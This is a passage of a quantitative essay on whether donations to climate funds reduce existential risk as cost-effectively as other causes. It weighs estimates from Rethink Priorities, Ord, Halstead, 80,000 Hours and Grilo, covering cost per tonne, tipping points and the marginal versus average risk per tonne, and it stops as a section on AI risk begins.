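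Rethink Priorities then added economic damage by combining GIVE's social cost of carbon ($195 per tonne) with its air-pollution data. It valued every life equally, wherever and whenever the death occurs, and weighted lost income with η at 1. This raised the benefit to about 1,600 income-weighted dollars per tonne, roughly eight times the starting figure. Dividing by $2 per tonne gives a return of about 800 times the donation, compared with Coefficient Giving's bar of about 2,000 times for global health grants.

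Rethink Priorities then raised that return by 25% to account for tipping points, using a model that covers eight of them, and thinks this increase is probably too small. Finally, it multiplied the result by two or by five to allow for slower economic growth.

| What the estimate includes | Weighted dollars per tonne | Return at $2 per tonne | Share of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and economic damage in GIVE, plus air pollution | 1,600 | 800 | 40% |
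| Tipping points added | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Growth effects added, low estimate | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Growth effects added, higher estimate | 10,000 | 5,000 | 250% |

The result depends on the growth multiplier, without which climate funds reach half the bar. Rethink Priorities calls a factor of two the lower bound, but the evidence does not establish that the right factor is at least that high. The increase of about 50% that Moore and colleagues found would give a return of only 1,500, although Bilal and Känzig's figure is more than six times GIVE's. Still, leaving growth effects out altogether is hard to defend, and Rethink Priorities cites the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, who call the omission "absurd".

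Rethink Priorities also applies the multiplier to the whole return, including the part that comes from deaths. Slower growth might cause more deaths, but there is no obvious reason it should double the number killed by heat or soot. At $10,000 per life, saving lives would alone account for a return of roughly 320 to 510, based on the value of a life implied by the bar. If growth effects double only the rest, the total with tipping points is about 1,400 to 1,600, below the bar. If they multiply the rest by five, the total is about 2,400 to 3,400, still above the bar. The comparison also applies no growth multiplier to health programmes, so the objection to Hillebrandt's use of the $417 applies here too.

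Other choices may make climate look worse than it should. Rethink Priorities reports medians, but a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation needs means, and a few very high estimates of climate damage can pull the mean far above the median. The result also depends on the cost per tonne. At about $0.80 per tonne, climate funds would reach the bar with no allowance for tipping points or growth. At $3.50, the top of Rethink Priorities' range, they would reach only 57% of it, even after adding tipping points and doubling the total for growth.

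## How much existential risk climate change contributes

To convert tonnes into basis points, our donor also needs the probability that warming ends civilisation. Published estimates differ by a factor of 100. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord restated the estimate from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, a 1 in 1,000 chance (10 basis points) of existential catastrophe from climate change over 100 years. *Climate change*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance at about 1 in 10,000 (1 basis point). What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a book-length report by the researcher John Halstead, gives a best guess of 1 in 100,000 (0.1 basis points) for the risk that warming leads to a catastrophic war between major powers.

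Warming could cause an existential catastrophe directly, by making the planet too hot to live on or farm, or indirectly, by making some other catastrophe more likely. We can learn a good deal about the direct risk from physical evidence, but very little about the indirect risk.

### Runaway warming, heat and farming

On current policy, the most likely warming is about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, according to *Climate change and longtermism*, the summary of Halstead's report. It puts the chance of 4°C at about 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%.

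It would take far more warming than that for heat alone to kill everyone. The mechanism usually suggested is a runaway greenhouse effect. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water. In a full runaway, the oceans evaporate completely and the surface reaches about 1,300°C. A milder version, the moist greenhouse, begins when the average surface temperature reaches about 67°C, compared with 15°C today. Crops would die almost everywhere long before the oceans disappeared.

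There is probably too little fossil fuel to cause either a runaway or a moist greenhouse. Halstead estimates that people could recover at most 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, equivalent to about 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning it all would raise the concentration of carbon dioxide from about 415 parts per million (ppm) to about 1,600. In one study he reviews, the climate nearly reaches a runaway greenhouse at 3,300 ppm, but only on "the most alarmist assumptions possible". Another study found a moist greenhouse at 1,500 ppm, but on a planet covered by an ocean 50 metres deep. Adjusting for that raises the threshold to about 4,400 ppm. The Earth has also been more than 17°C warmer than today several times without entering a runaway greenhouse.

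A 2019 study by Tapio Schneider and colleagues modeled a nearer danger, the breakup of low ocean clouds that reflect sunlight. In the model, the clouds break up at around 1,200 ppm, which adds 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would already have occurred. Many scientists think the model is too simple, though there is no consensus, and under other assumptions the threshold could be as high as 2,200 ppm. Current policy leads to around 550 ppm in 2100. Halstead puts the chance of passing 1,200 ppm by then at probably below 0.1%.

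Even 13°C of warming would probably leave survivors. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics, and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. Halstead expects staple crops to fail across much of the tropics and subtropics, while farming continues in places such as Canada and Russia. He thinks it would take more than 20°C to destroy food production completely in the main farming regions.

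Estimates of the death toll from extreme warming vary widely. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a world 13°C warmer would probably mean hundreds of millions of deaths. Richards and colleagues (2023) estimated about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if the world warmed by 8 to 12°C or more. A participant in the forum discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* objects that the study held the area of cropland constant, so farmers in its model could not move to land that had become warm enough. Either death toll would be unprecedented but would fall short of extinction, so the disaster would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

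Halstead turns this evidence into probabilities in three ways, all covering the whole future:

1 in 500,000 (people burn all recoverable fuel) × 1 in 10 (this causes a runaway or moist greenhouse) = 1 in 5 million

1 in 500,000 (people burn all recoverable fuel) × 1 in 6 (warming passes about 10°C) = 1 in 3 million

1 in 100,000 (carbon dioxide passes 1,200 ppm) × 1 in 2 (the cloud study is right) = 1 in 200,000

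The assumptions about harm are deliberately pessimistic. The 1 in 10 figure comes from a researcher whose view Halstead thinks is too gloomy, and the other two calculations treat 10°C of warming or the loss of the clouds as certain extinction, which he doubts. The assumptions about emissions are much less cautious. Putting the chance that humanity burns all its recoverable fuel at 1 in 500,000 means being 99.9998% sure that it won't. That figure comes from what Halstead calls a back-of-the-envelope model. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk from runaway warming would be 1 in 10,000, as high as the 80,000 Hours figure for all routes combined.

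Halstead's earlier work is another reason for caution. In 2018 he estimated a risk of up to 3.5% (*Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*), though he warned that it might plausibly be below 1%. His later figure of 1 in 3 million is about 100,000 times lower, although both estimates treat 10°C of warming as the extinction threshold. In 2018 he gave a 15% chance to a concentration of 900 ppm in 2100, and used economist Martin Weitzman's estimate that this concentration had a 6.6% chance of causing more than 10°C of warming. Halstead now thinks that many older climate studies exaggerated the chance of extreme warming because they began by assuming that 3°C and 20°C were equally likely responses to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Better evidence explains much of the fall, but an estimate that changed this much in about five years should have a wide margin of error.

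### War, state failure and weaker defences

80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from climate change below 1 in a million and the indirect risk about a hundred times higher. In the indirect route Halstead finds most plausible, failed harvests cause civil conflict, which draws in other states. A war between major powers could then cause an existential catastrophe through engineered pathogens, badly controlled AI or weapons that do not yet exist.

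The evidence for these links is uneven. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008) found that when one of two countries has a civil war, the chance of a military dispute between them rises by 50% to 80%, though most such disputes stop short of war. Large flows of refugees across borders also raise the risk of conflict between states, but most people who flee storms and floods stay in their own country and soon return. The evidence for wars over water is weaker still. A catalogue of disputes over shared rivers between 1948 and 2000 contains no formal wars, and the commission that manages the Indus survived two wars between India and Pakistan. Economic hardship doesn't reliably lead to war either. From 1495 to 1918, wars were most severe near the end of economic upswings.

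The risk also depends on which countries fight. War between the United States and Russia or China could do the most damage, but Halstead sees little connection between warming and those rivalries. He finds a climate-driven war between India and Pakistan more plausible, since both countries are hot and about 40% of workers in each are in farming. His best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe through climate-driven war is 1 in 100,000.

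Halstead also gives a pessimistic estimate of 1 in 1,000. He assumes that climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them, so climate change accounts for about 7% of the risk of that war. He also assumes that conflict between the two countries accounts for 30% of the biological risk from great-power war and 10% of the AI risk from it. Together, these assumptions imply that climate change contributes about 2% of the war-related biological risk and 0.7% of the war-related AI risk. The absolute risk depends on how dangerous great-power war is, so a donor who disagrees with Halstead about the risk from pathogens or AI will also reach a different estimate for climate change.

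Climate change could also add to existential risk indirectly through routes other than war. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments may become less stable as failing farms reduce tax revenue, and that countries in crisis may cooperate less on pandemics or nuclear weapons. A desperate state might try to cool the planet with technology that nobody can safely test at full scale. If a different catastrophe destroyed civilisation, survivors would have to rebuild in a harsher climate, perhaps without the easily burned fuels that powered the first industrial economies.

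The guide estimates climate change's contribution to other dangers as a whole, without calculating a probability for each. It starts from the direct risk of about 1 in a million and guesses that this contribution is at most a few orders of magnitude larger, "so something like 1 in 10,000". An earlier version started from a direct risk of 1 in 10,000 and allowed at most one order of magnitude for indirect effects, giving 1 in 1,000. Between the two versions, the total fell tenfold while the multiplier rose from ten to a hundred, which suggests that the total is an overall impression and the multiplier was chosen to fit it.

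### Why the figures are so far apart

| Estimate | Chance | Basis points | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Under 0.01 | Extinction, no period given |
| 80,000 Hours, through other risks | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Extinction, no period given |
| Halstead, direct, highest of three | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | Extinction at any time |
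| Halstead, through war, best guess | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Existential catastrophe |
| Halstead, through war, pessimistic | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Existential catastrophe |

Ord and Halstead disagree much more about the physical extremes than the hundredfold gap between their headline figures suggests, because those figures measure different things. Halstead, who did some of the research for Ord's climate chapter, reads Ord's 1 in 1,000 as the risk of direct extinction and says that it rests largely on runaway warming. He thinks the risk over the next 100 years is at least ten times smaller than the risk over all time, because burning all the recoverable fuel would take about 400 years. With that adjustment, his 10°C calculation puts the direct risk over the next 100 years at 1 in 30 million or less, at least 30,000 times below Ord's estimate.

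Ord's and Halstead's estimates differ partly because they treat scientific uncertainty differently. In 2012 the climate scientists Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson judged a full runaway greenhouse effect unlikely even in principle, but said they could not rule out a much warmer state because the physics of hot, steamy atmospheres is poorly understood. Someone who allows a small chance that the models are badly wrong will get a figure nearer to Ord's. Halstead replies that the models could also be wrong in the other direction, and that without emissions the world might enter an ice age. This is a weak reply, since he also considers an ice age extremely unlikely at today's carbon dioxide levels. If the world turns out cooler than the models predict, a tiny risk can only fall to zero, but if it turns out warmer by the same amount, the risk could be many times larger.

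Ord has also lowered his estimate, without giving a new number. The worst emissions scenario no longer looks plausible, and scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. When Ord wrote his book, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the figure was higher. It now gives 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance that the figure is below 5°C. Ord says that he usually rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten and that none has changed much. His 1 in 1,000 could therefore mean anything from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000.

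*Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* takes the geometric mean of Ord's estimate of 10 basis points and Halstead's of 0.1, which gives Grilo's figure of 1 basis point, used in the first section. But if a donor thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right, the expected risk is their arithmetic mean, about 5 basis points. Using that figure would make the fund look about five times more cost-effective.

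### The case that the estimates are too low

Lower expected warming may not reduce the danger if each degree does more harm than scientists thought. A commenter on the forum page for *The Precipice Revisited* points out that between 2014 and 2022 the IPCC lowered the temperatures it associates with given levels of risk, by about a degree for some global risks. The commenter is somewhat suspicious of the change but thinks it could offset the fall in expected warming. Kemp (2023), a researcher on global catastrophes, cites the same shift as the best sign that the climate threat looks worse as scientists learn more.

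*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to bad and worst-case warming. If so, the lack of a known route to collapse may only show that few people have looked for one. Halstead's report supports part of this complaint. It describes research on farming above 4.4°C as limited and finds no studies of how society would cope if the clouds broke up.

Critics who study systemic risk object to the method as well as the inputs. They see climate change as a pressure that weakens many connected systems at once. For example, drought could ruin harvests in several exporting countries in the same year. Governments might then ban food exports, which would raise prices. If a state collapsed as a result, it might be unable to contain an epidemic. Halstead's estimate of indirect risk omits such chains of events because it includes only risk from war between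 India and Pakistan or India and China.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, defends his 1 in 10,000 estimate against this kind of argument. He says that such scenarios need many unlikely things to happen, and that even a large catastrophe would fall far short of an existential one. If five independent steps each have a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. But the critics deny that the steps are independent. If the first step has a 10% chance and each later one becomes 50% likely once the step before it has happened, the chance of all five is about 1 in 160. Hilton accepts that there may also be many such chains.

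His other point is harder to answer, because the best-studied tipping points threaten enormous harm that falls short of extinction. A collapse of the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, and without irrigation, arable farming in Britain might shrink from 32% of the land to 7%. Model estimates of the chance of collapse range from 1% to 5% with 4°C of warming, and *Climate change and longtermism* says they are probably too low. Rethink Priorities' 2026 allowance for eight tipping points, described in the previous section, also covers ordinary damage, not the end of civilisation.

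The systemic argument is a good reason to distrust a figure as low as 1 in 100,000, but it does not provide an alternative probability. It is most persuasive about mass death and the collapse of states. To convert it into basis points of existential risk, a donor still has to guess how often a collapse would be permanent.

### Who gets credit for preventing a war

Indirect risk can also be counted twice. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that ends civilisation, and the chance would be 0.98% without climate change. Stopping climate change would remove two basis points of risk. Preventing war would remove 100, including the same two. Each figure is correct for solving that one problem alone, but adding them gives 102 basis points of benefit from a risk of 100.

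Climate change and another cause can each account for all of the same risk. If a catastrophe happens only when a harvest fails during a hostile rivalry, then preventing either the harvest failure or the rivalry prevents the catastrophe, so climate groups and peace groups can each claim the full reduction in risk.

Our donor can still compare two funds by estimating how much the next $100,000 to each would lower the total risk, given what everyone else is doing. These estimates change when others act. If diplomats halved the chance of war, climate work would prevent about half as much war-related risk. A funder who supports both causes should therefore estimate their joint effect instead of adding up separate estimates.

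The comparison is also unfair if it counts indirect effects for climate but not for AI or pandemics. 80,000 Hours notes that a pandemic can raise tensions between states, much as warming can. For nuclear war, Hilton estimates a direct risk of 1 in 10,000 and an indirect risk of 1 in 1,000, so most of that risk is indirect too. Halstead argues that larger direct threats should generally have larger indirect effects, which is plausible but hard to test.

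The same basis point of existential risk reduction can count toward both climate and AI safety. If warming contributed to a war that pushed rivals to rush out unsafe AI, a climate grant could lower existential risk by making the war less likely, and an AI safety grant could do so by making the AI safer.

### If transformative AI comes first

Most of the existential risk from climate change lies decades or centuries away. AI that transforms the economy could arrive before then and either remove the risk or destroy civilisation. Halstead's report cites a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that AI will be better than humans at all relevant tasks by 2042. A donor who now expects such systems within a few years has more reason to discount distant climate risks.

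The chance that AI kills everyone first only slightly reduces the existential risk from climate change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average Metaculus forecast gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. If AI has a 3% chance of ending civilisation before warming could, the climate risk falls by 3%, from one basis point to 0.97. With Ord's 10% estimate for AI, it would fall to 0.9.

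A large discount therefore depends on AI solving the climate problem, perhaps through cheaper clean energy, carbon removal or heat-tolerant crops. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the climate risk comes after 2040 and there is a 60% chance that AI will have removed this later risk by then. The donor should still count 46% of the original estimate. To cut the estimate tenfold, the donor would have to be certain that AI will remove all the later risk. Uncertainty about AI timelines thus matters much less than the hundredfold disagreement over the risk itself.

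AI could also make warming worse. Rapid economic growth driven by AI would need a lot of energy, and Halstead notes that the standard economic scenarios do not include such growth. Emissions would rise or fall depending on whether clean energy grew faster than total demand.

Climate change might matter more if it disrupts the years when people are deciding how to control powerful AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that warming will make a period of rapid technological change harder to predict, and calls this a possible reason to work on climate. A commenter on Grilo's analysis suggests that an abrupt climate disaster could lead people to build AI with worse values, which could add significantly to the value of cutting emissions. Halstead is more doubtful, because he expects the AI risk from war to come almost entirely from the United States and China, and thinks that warming has little effect on relations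 between them.

How much a climate donation could reduce AI risk depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, emissions averted by a grant today will have barely changed the temperature by then, and food reserves or disaster planning would do more to keep governments stable. If it takes several decades, averted emissions have more time to reduce climate disruption. The argument for climate work as a way to make AI safer is therefore strongest for donors who expect AI to develop slowly.

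## From climate's total risk to the risk per tonne

The estimates in the previous section describe the existential risk from warming as a whole. Our donor's 50,000 tonnes are about one part in 75 million of the emissions expected this century, so the donor needs to know how much of that risk to attribute to each tonne. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund* divides the total risk by the total tonnes, which is a fairly harmless shortcut. Grilo's result of 0.64 basis points per billion dollars depends far more on the cost per tonne he used.

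### The calculation

With Grilo's average inputs, the sum looks like this:

1 basis point ÷ 3.76 trillion tonnes = about 0.27 basis points per trillion tonnes

2,340 tonnes per dollar × $1 billion = 2.34 trillion tonnes

2.34 trillion tonnes × 0.273 basis points per trillion tonnes = 0.64 basis points

Dividing 1 by 3.76 gives 0.266, slightly less than the 0.273 Grilo used. He treated every input as uncertain and drew 10 million random sets of values. The average of 1 ÷ emissions over those draws is a little higher than 1 ÷ average emissions.

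The emissions figure has held up well. Grilo based it on projections by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that projects emissions and warming under governments' policies. In 2022 the group expected current policies to cause 2.5 to 2.9°C of warming by 2100, and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the figure at 2.7°C. The group's *Emissions Gaps* (2026) projects emissions of 53 to 59 billion tonnes in 2035. If annual emissions were at that level from 2020 to 2100, they would total 4.3 to 4.8 trillion tonnes, and the risk per tonne would be 12% to 21% lower than Grilo's.

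The end date for counting emissions matters more. Grilo counted emissions only up to 2100 and acknowledged that leaving out later emissions makes the fund look better than it is. Ord's risk estimate covers 100 years from 2021, but Halstead's has no end date. If people emit another 3.76 trillion tonnes after 2100, and the risk estimate includes the harm from those emissions, the risk per tonne halves.

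Grilo's distribution for the total risk is surprisingly narrow, with 90% of the draws between 0.15 and 2.5 basis points. It gives only about a 1 in 4 million chance that the risk is 10 basis points or more, even though Ord's estimate of 10 is one of the inputs. The narrow spread doesn't change the mean, but a donor who finds Ord's estimate persuasive should replace the whole distribution.

### How rare draws set the mean

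For the cost per tonne, Grilo used Ackva's guess, a 95% interval of $0.0001 to $10, and fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to it. The median is about 3 cents per tonne, or 31.6 tonnes per dollar. The mean number of tonnes per dollar is 2,340, about 75 times the median.

The gap arises because a dollar can't avert less than zero tonnes in this model, but there is no limit on how many it can avert. If the cost turns out to be 100 times higher than the middle value, the dollar averts about 31 fewer tonnes. If the cost turns out to be 100 times lower, it averts about 3,100 more. For a lognormal distribution, the exact relationship is:

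mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so σ is ln(10 ÷ 0.0001) ÷ 3.92, or about 2.94. That makes the multiplier about 75 and the mean about 2,360. Grilo's simulation gave a slightly lower figure by chance.

About 84% of the mean comes from the 2.5% of cases in which averting a tonne costs less than $0.0001. Those cases lie outside the interval Ackva gave, so most of the result depends on the shape of the distribution in a range he had called unlikely. Half of the mean comes from about one case in 600, in which a dollar averts at least 176,000 tonnes. At that rate, $21 million would avert all the emissions expected this century, and the fund has already granted $75.9 million.

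Even the mean is hard to believe if taken literally. It implies that $1.6 billion would avert all emissions from 2020 to 2100, and that the fund's grants so far will avert 178 billion tonnes, more than three years of the world's current emissions.

The results are very sensitive to the interval. Raising the lower bound from $0.0001 to $0.001 while keeping the upper bound at $10 cuts the mean to about 158 tonnes per dollar and the fund's result to 0.043 basis points per billion dollars. Keeping Ackva's interval but cutting off the curve at both ends gives about 410 tonnes per dollar. Making the interval ten times wider in each direction raises the mean 63-fold, so assuming more uncertainty about the cost makes the fund look more cost-effective.

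The mean cost in the same distribution is $2.36 per tonne, which inverts to 0.42 tonnes per dollar, less than 1/5,000 of the mean that Grilo used. Grilo averaged the right quantity, since a donor with a fixed sum wants the mean of tonnes per dollar, as the first section explained. But that mean is only as reliable as the tail of the distribution, and nobody has defended the tail used here.

Grilo noted that the mean is about 70 times the 31.4 tonnes per dollar that Founders Pledge once gave as an optimistic estimate for the Clean Air Task Force's future projects. That estimate nearly equals the median of his distribution, so about half of his simulated cases exceed it. David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, commented that the mean was around five orders of magnitude better than typical climate measures such as subsidies for renewable energy.

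A lognormal distribution also has no negative values, which rules out the possibility, raised in the dispute over 45Q, that a grant increases emissions.

### Later figures for the cost

Two years later, Grilo's *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities* (2024) compared the fund with health and animal charities, using a central estimate of 3.41 tonnes per dollar and a plausible range of 0.182 to 31.4. The central estimate is nearly 700 times lower than the earlier mean. Ackva told Grilo that the central estimate was roughly right.

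The new figure came from Founders Pledge's 2018 analysis of the Clean Air Task Force. A commenter, Matthew Dahlhausen, called it not credible. He objected that it assumed the group's advocacy for nuclear power would lead to reactors cheap enough to replace 0.5% to 2% of coal power. He thought the true percentages were far lower and that the advocacy was as likely to raise emissions as to reduce them.

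Ackva agreed that the old calculation was a poor basis for the estimate, but defended an expected cost of roughly $0.10 to $10 per tonne with a different argument. Direct action can avert a tonne for about $100. Advocacy might achieve ten times as much per dollar, a multiplier he says many funders assume for policy work. Choosing projects that could transform a technology or attract other donors' money might add another factor of ten, which brings the cost to $1 per tonne. He would then adjust for grants that replace other funding and for projects that fail.

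This argument makes costs of about a dollar per tonne plausible, although the second factor of ten rests on little more than a judgement that several mechanisms could supply it. The argument does not support costs of a hundredth of a cent per tonne. Treating Ackva's new range as a 95% interval of a lognormal distribution gives a median of one tonne per dollar and a mean of two. The choice between mean and median barely matters now that the range is so much narrower.

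### The same sum at $2 per tonne

Rethink Priorities' median of about $2 per tonne falls within Ackva's later range. With the total risk still at one basis point, the calculation becomes:

3.76 trillion tonnes per basis point × $2 per tonne = $7.5 trillion per basis point

Grilo's slightly higher risk per tonne would make it $7.3 trillion. The result changes in proportion to the total risk:

Ord's 10 basis points: 0.376 trillion tonnes per basis point × $2 = $0.75 trillion

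Halstead's 0.1 basis points: 37.6 trillion tonnes per basis point × $2 = $75 trillion

The arithmetic mean of the two estimates, about 5 basis points, gives about $1.5 trillion. Rethink Priorities' cost range of $0.50 to $3.50 per tonne matters less than the choice of risk estimate. At a risk of one basis point, that range gives $1.9 trillion to $13 trillion.

A simpler estimate appears in the comments on *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*. It assumes 1,000 tonnes per dollar, a gain of 0.1 basis points from removing all climate risk, and 4 trillion tonnes of emissions:

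1,000 tonnes per dollar × 0.1 basis points ÷ 4 trillion tonnes = 0.025 basis points per billion dollars

This is about 26 times lower than Grilo's result, mainly because the assumed risk is ten times smaller. It still relies on an extremely low cost per tonne, since $4 billion would avert all 4 trillion tonnes. At $2 per tonne, the same calculation gives $80 trillion per basis point.

| Version | Tonnes per dollar | Total risk, basis points | Basis points per billion dollars | Cost per basis point |
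|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model, mean | 2,340 | 1 | 0.64 | $1.6 billion |
| 2022 model, median | 31.6 | 0.8 | 0.006 | $160 billion |
| 2022 model, lower bound raised to $0.001 | 158 | 1 | 0.043 | $23 billion |
| Estimate in the comments | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | $40 billion |
| Cost figure from 2024 | 3.41 | 1 | 0.0009 | $1.1 trillion |
| $2 per tonne | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00013 | $7.5 trillion |
| $2 per tonne, Ord's risk | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0013 | $0.75 trillion |
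| $2 per tonne, Halstead's risk | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.000013 | $75 trillion |

At $2 per tonne and a total risk of one basis point, our donor's $100,000 lowers existential risk by about 1 in 750 billion. The reduction is 1 in 75 billion using Ord's estimate of the total risk, and 1 in 7.5 trillion using Halstead's.

These costs apply only to small donations. Nobody could buy a whole basis point for $7.5 trillion through such charities, because that would require averting every tonne emitted this century at $2 each, and the cheap opportunities would run out long before then.

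Founders Pledge accepts Grilo's conclusion that the best climate projects are not among the most effective ways to reduce existential risk, and the lower figures strengthen it. At $2 per tonne, the fund falls short of the median of the funding bars he collected by a factor of about 16,000, rather than three.

### The next tonne and the average tonne

Our donor needs the marginal risk per tonne, which is higher than the average if the danger rises faster than emissions do.

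Suppose the risk is proportional to total emissions (E) raised to some power n:

total risk = a × Eⁿ

average risk per tonne = a × Eⁿ⁻¹

marginal risk per tonne = n × a × Eⁿ⁻¹

If risk grows with the nth power of emissions, the marginal risk per tonne is n times the average. For example, cutting emissions by 1% removes 1% of a risk proportional to emissions, but about 3% of a risk that grows with the cube of emissions.

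The year in which a tonne is emitted makes little difference, because warming depends mainly on the total that people have emitted. Averting a tonne in 2030 lowers the total in 2100 by about as much as averting one in 2090. Uncertainty about the climate's sensitivity doesn't change the factor of n either, because if each tonne causes twice as much warming as expected, the last tonne also causes twice as much.

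In this formula, however, total emissions include everything people emitted before 2020. Grilo divided the whole risk by future emissions alone, which makes each future tonne look more dangerous. According to Climate Action Tracker, the world had warmed by 1.3°C in 2024 and is heading for 2.7°C by 2100, so future emissions account for roughly half of that warming. If warming is proportional to emissions, the marginal risk is about n/2 times Grilo's figure.

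The two errors thus roughly cancel if the risk grows with the square of emissions. If it grows in proportion to emissions, the true marginal risk is about half of Grilo's figure, and if it grows with the fourth power, the true marginal risk is about double that figure.

Economists sometimes assume a much steeper rise. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, note that some models use a power law with a large exponent to represent catastrophe, while others use a sudden jump at a threshold. But even a tenth power would raise the risk per tonne to only about five times Grilo's figure. By comparison, Ord's and Halstead's estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of 100, and the costs per tonne in the table's first and sixth rows differ by a factor of nearly 5,000.

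The economist Robert Pindyck used a similar average for ordinary climate damage in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). He asked several hundred climate scientists and economists how likely they thought a large loss of output was, and how much slower emissions would have to grow to prevent it. He then divided the value of preventing a loss of 20% or more of world GDP by the total emission cuts needed. Most answers implied $80 to $300 per tonne, compared with about $40 in official US estimates at the time.

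Pindyck prefers an average partly because it can guide policy over decades, which is of little use to someone making a single donation. Another of his reasons does apply to our donor, which is that experts can at least offer opinions about large cuts in emissions, but none can say what will happen if people emit one tonne less this year. Published estimates of existential risk likewise cover only the total.

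Pindyck also divides by only the emissions cuts needed to prevent the worst outcomes, while Grilo divides by all future emissions, as if the risk would disappear only once emissions did. Climate Action Tracker's most optimistic scenario, in which governments meet all their announced targets, leads to 1.9°C of warming. Reaching 1.9°C instead of 2.7°C would prevent about 57% of the warming still to come. If that were enough to remove nearly all the existential risk, the average risk per averted tonne would be about 1.75 times Grilo's figure.

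A marginal rate can give the wrong answer for a large change. Méjean and colleagues assign extinction a probability in each period, which climate policy can lower. They use one formula for small policy changes but compare complete scenarios for large ones. Suppose the risk grows with the cube of warming. Cutting warming from 2.7°C to 1.9°C would then remove 65% of the risk, but multiplying the initial marginal rate by the whole cut would give 89%. This error matters when assessing a global treaty but is negligible for a donor averting 50,000 tonnes.

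All these versions assume that extra warming raises existential risk. One commenter on Grilo's analysis suggests that warming might also reduce food losses if something such as soot from a nuclear war suddenly blocked sunlight. If so, the net risk per tonne would be lower than any of these figures, but the commenter doesn't estimate by how much.

### When a threshold breaks the average

The power law assumes that risk rises smoothly. If there were instead a threshold at a known level of emissions, the tonne that crossed it would add all the risk. Suppose civilisation would collapse if emissions this century passed 3.5 trillion tonnes, and the world were certain to emit 3.76 trillion. A charity that averted 50,000 tonnes would make no difference unless others averted the remaining 260 billion. If the world were heading for only 10,000 tonnes above the threshold, the same charity would prevent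 the collapse.

Nobody knows where such a threshold is or exactly how much people will emit. A small cut in emissions therefore has a small chance of preventing the world from crossing it, and expected risk still rises smoothly with emissions. Wiskich (2019) describes a simple case in which each further step of warming is equally likely to trigger a tipping point, up to some maximum temperature. Below that maximum, the risk is proportional to future warming. Each future tonne then carries the same risk, so dividing the total risk by future emissions, as Grilo does, gives exactly the marginal risk per tonne.

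This version follows *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), which models a policymaker who also learns where the threshold might be by watching what happens. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.3°C and 4.3°C. Warming from 1.3°C to 1.4°C then has a 1 in 30 chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 3.3°C without crossing it, the threshold must lie within the next 1°C, so the next tenth of a degree has a 1 in 10 chance. In the paper's simulations, possible tipping points raise the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lower the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

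The risk can also depend on how long the world stays hot. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), the chance of tipping each year is proportional to the warming since 2000, and 2°C of warming since then gives a chance of about 0.7% a year. An extra tenth of a degree adds about 0.035 percentage points a year, or about 0.35 points over a decade. Averting a tonne in 2030 therefore reduces the risk more than averting one in 2090, because it lowers the temperature for many more years.

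Grilo's average is less reliable if the danger begins far beyond the warming people expect. The cloud breakup described in the previous section might begin at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than twice the level that current policy leads to in 2100. Almost all of that risk comes from unlikely futures with very high emissions, so the risk per tonne depends on how quickly the chance of reaching 1,200 falls as emissions fall. If averting a trillion tonnes would halve that chance, the first tonnes averted remove risk about 2.6 times as fast as the average implies, or nearly nine times as fast if it would cut the chance tenfold.

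The average overstates the risk per tonne if the world is almost certain to pass the threshold anyway. Suppose the danger begins between 1.5°C and 2°C and the world is heading for 2.7°C. The total risk could be large while the risk per tonne is close to zero, because a small cut would only delay the crossing. The donor would do better to fund preparations for the consequences, unless enough other people were also cutting emissions to bring peak warming back near the threshold.

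## How much AI risk a donated dollar removes

If climate donations cost $2 per tonne and the total existential risk from climate change is one basis point, a billion dollars of donations removes about 0.00013 basis points of existential risk. Our donor needs the same figure for AI safety. The total risk from AI is probably much larger, but AI safety has no unit equivalent to the tonne, so estimates of a donation's effect have to be guessed more or less directly.

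### How large the risk is

In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the next 100 years. That is 1,000 basis points, a hundred times his figure for climate change. Other estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty.
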